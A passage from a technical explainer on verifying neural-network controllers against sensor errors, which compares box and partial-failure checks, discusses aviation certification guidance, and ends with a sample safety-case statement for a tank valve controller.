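Linear bounds can help. Everett describes how CROWN, a bound-propagation method, finds a linear function $\ell(x)$ that never exceeds the network's output anywhere in the box. It follows that

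$$P(f(x) < 0.6) \le P(\ell(x) < 0.6) + P(x \notin X).$$

The first term accounts for errors that cancel, because $\ell$ adds them with their signs. Widening the box shrinks the second term but loosens the linear bound, so the engineer has to try several widths. The upper limit on the valve opening needs the same calculation with a linear function that never falls below the output.

### Arguments for the box

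A failure list covers only the faults that somebody thought of, whereas a box covers any fault, foreseen or not, whose errors are small enough to fit inside it. Everett treats sensor noise, poor state estimates and attacks alike as uncertainty at the network's input. But a stuck or dead sensor can easily produce errors larger than any $\varepsilon$ at which a useful controller would pass verification.

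Attackers are a better reason to use the box. Someone who controls the data link between the sensors and the network can give every error its most harmful sign, so the tiny probabilities for random noise no longer apply. But an attacker needs to keep the errors small only if large ones would set off an alarm. If an alarm reliably catches any error above a known size, that size is a sensible value for $\varepsilon$.

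The box also covers a bias shared by every sensor, which a k-of-n set with a small $k$ leaves out, but it may be larger than necessary for this purpose. A controller with six weights of 0.12 and six of −0.12 fails the box check at 0.15, just as B does, even though a bias shared by all twelve sensors cancels out. An engineer worried only about shared bias can check the controller with one unknown value added to every reading, provided that the bias is the same in each sensor.

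A new plant has no failure records, but its data sheets usually state how accurate the sensors are, which is enough to choose $\varepsilon$. This is only a small practical advantage, because a k-of-n check that lets failed sensors report any value doesn't need records either, only a choice of $k$. The engineer needs data to attach a probability to either result.

### Arguments for partial failure

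Partial-failure checks cover events that maintenance staff recognise and that certification already examines. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions that engineers evaluate before regulators approve aircraft software. How well the checks match these conditions depends on the list of sensor groups that may fail together. A list of single failures would miss the largest risk in the example above.

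These checks are also easier for the controller to pass than a check over a box wide enough to cover the same failures. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, Liu makes a related criticism of boxes built from the range of each input in the training data. Such boxes ignore the strong correlations between aircraft sensors, and counterexamples from outside the conditions the system is meant for are meaningless for certification. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which leading verifiers can handle directly.

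Like the correlation constraints described earlier, the hull fits readings from working sensors but probably excludes readings from a broken one. An engineer who dismissed every counterexample outside the hull could miss a real failure, so the operating conditions have to include the expected failures explicitly.

The k-of-n check can also be used with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that can cause it. Analysts look for the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident, then add up their probabilities to get an upper limit on the accident's probability. A counterexample with as few failed sensors as possible is a candidate for one of these combinations. A proof for $k=1$ shows that no single sensor failure is enough to cause a bad action. A box counterexample, with twelve slightly wrong readings, has no obvious place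 in the tree.

The tree can make the result look more precise than it is, because its probabilities depend on the same assumptions about shared causes. The engineer also still needs a closed-loop analysis to determine whether an unacceptable valve setting could lead to an accident.

### The bound as a contract

Cheng and colleagues describe an interface between sensors and network that, with probabilities added, becomes a contract between two teams. The sensor team promises that errors will stay inside $X$ in all but a fraction $p$ of missions, and the network team proves that every reading in $X$ leads to an acceptable action. If both teams use the same $X$, the probability of an unacceptable action is at most $p$.

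The contract also shows which changes require new work. Suppose a supplier replaces the thermometers and the noise limit rises from 0.05 to 0.06 on every sensor. B can still lose one sensor and stay within its limits, so the network team only has to rerun the proof. At 0.07 the worst change is 0.212, which is too large, so the teams need better sensors or a different controller.

The bound in Cheng and colleagues' paper limits the sum of the absolute errors. For B, the largest tolerable sum is $0.2/0.12 = 1.67$. This limit covers both an error of 0.138 in all twelve sensors and a hard failure of size 1 in one sensor with an error of 0.06 in each of the other eleven. A tolerates a sum of only $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$, because all the error could fall on its main sensor. For equal errors in every sensor, that guarantees only 0.027 per sensor, although A passes a box of 0.153. A limit on the sum therefore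 suits a controller with even weights, but for a controller like A it excludes errors that the controller can tolerate.

The bound also applies to every input that the network classifies with enough confidence, not just to one nominal reading. This makes the guarantee much more useful in deployment, where the sensor team can't know which reading will come next.

### What aviation guidance supports

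Some of the most detailed work on using such proofs as evidence comes from aviation. EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded from their 2023 bearing-life project that formal methods can provide evidence for a set of key certification objectives. They also used statistical techniques, for example to assess data quality, and recommended no particular tool. The network in their test case produced advice for maintenance staff on the ground, so the result supports using proofs as evidence but doesn't establish that a network can safely control an aircraft.

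Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins Aerospace, suggests starting with networks that have a few numerical sensor inputs with known limits. He thinks certification could be feasible for these even where a failure would be catastrophic, while complex networks such as those that process images can't yet meet the requirements. The tank controller would belong to the simpler group. However, this is one company's view, and Cofer also calls for a full assurance process that covers the training data.

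Cofer uses "stability" for the response to disturbances around training points, which the verification literature calls local robustness. He uses "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operating conditions, which he compares to abnormal inputs. A box proof would therefore support a claim of stability in his sense, while a hard-failure proof is closer to his idea of robustness. A safety document should state the perturbation set in full, because readers can't tell from the word "robust" which property the engineer proved.

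*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a more demanding example, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a separate neural network, and a filter blocks images unlike the training data. The flight computer combines the three results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the report, which states that it isn't FAA policy.

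Paul and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network failure. In a "robustness failure", common disturbances missing from the training data, such as noise or a tilted image, lead to a wrong position. In an "out-of-distribution" failure, the inputs have changed, perhaps after a sensor update, and the filter blocks them, so the network gives no answer. An engineer should make the same distinction for the tank, because a missing valve command and a wrong one need different responses.

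They require the training data to exercise all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. That requirement doesn't cover attackers, so some other part of the safety argument would have to justify a worst-case box. They also accept that a network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal input, and they assign the remaining risk to the equipment that receives the answer. The flight computer must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

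The three cameras could also fail from a common cause, because darkness affects all of them at once. The network in the study had a mean squared error of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on morning, afternoon and cloudy images. If all three channels used this network and made similar mistakes, their results would agree and the disagreement alarm would not go off.

The formal rules are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

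In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its wider technical guidance that adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many controllers. EASA classifies operation with little or no real-time human intervention as advanced automation. A controller that moves a valve or a rudder without supervision would be in this category, which the first proposal leaves out.

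An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also late. In August 2025, the joint committee writing it aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until these documents are final, engineers will probably have to justify their choice of perturbation set to the regulator case by case.

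### What both proofs leave out

A controller can act wrongly with perfect sensors at an operating point that nobody checked. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance network that correctly turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. The verifier found that, even without sensor error, the network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Likewise, a proof around one reading of the hot tank doesn't show that the controller acts correctly when the tank is cold or filling.

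Checking more nominal readings helps but still leaves gaps between them. Ladner and colleagues describe another option, the "if-then" properties in the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which require the output to stay in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Proving one such property can cover a whole region of operation, but the output range has to be wide enough for every state in that region.

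The fault model can also be wrong. A sensor may report values outside its stated range, or a repair may connect two sensors to the same supply after the engineer has listed the groups. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that an analysis of a complex real-world system has found every failure condition. Plant staff can at least record each sensor fault and check whether it lies inside the verified set. A fault outside the set is a reason to reopen the analysis, even if the controller handled it well.

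Software around the network is a third source of risk. It may load an old version of the weights, swap two inputs or send the valve command late, and a proof about the network's mathematics would still be true. Paul and colleagues therefore verify the network twice, first after training and then on the target computer or a suitable substitute. They leave the software that prepares the images to a separate verification. Faults that last for many decisions also need the closed-loop methods described earlier.

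### A statement for the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The entry for controller B should give the set, the property, the estimated probability and the known weaknesses. With the illustrative figures from this section, it could read:

> At the nominal reading for the hot tank, controller B keeps the valve opening between 0.6 and 1.0 if any one of its twelve sensors reports any value from −1 to 1 and the other eleven are within 0.05 of their true values. A sound verifier proved all twelve cases, and the deployed program matched the verified network on our recorded test readings. The proof does not cover two or more failed sensors, which we estimate will occur in 5.6 missions per million, including 5 per million from a shared cause. The estimate assumes that each sensor fails in 1 mission out of 10,000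 and that 5% of those failures disable all twelve sensors. It excludes missions in which a working sensor exceeds the noise limit of 0.05, which we assess separately. Two failed sensors can push the valve opening outside the 0.6 to 1.0 range, and so can an error of 0.14 shared by all twelve. We calibrate the sensors with two independent instruments to reduce the risk of a shared error. This result concerns one decision at one operating point. Separate analyses cover other operating points, lasting faults and the software around the network.
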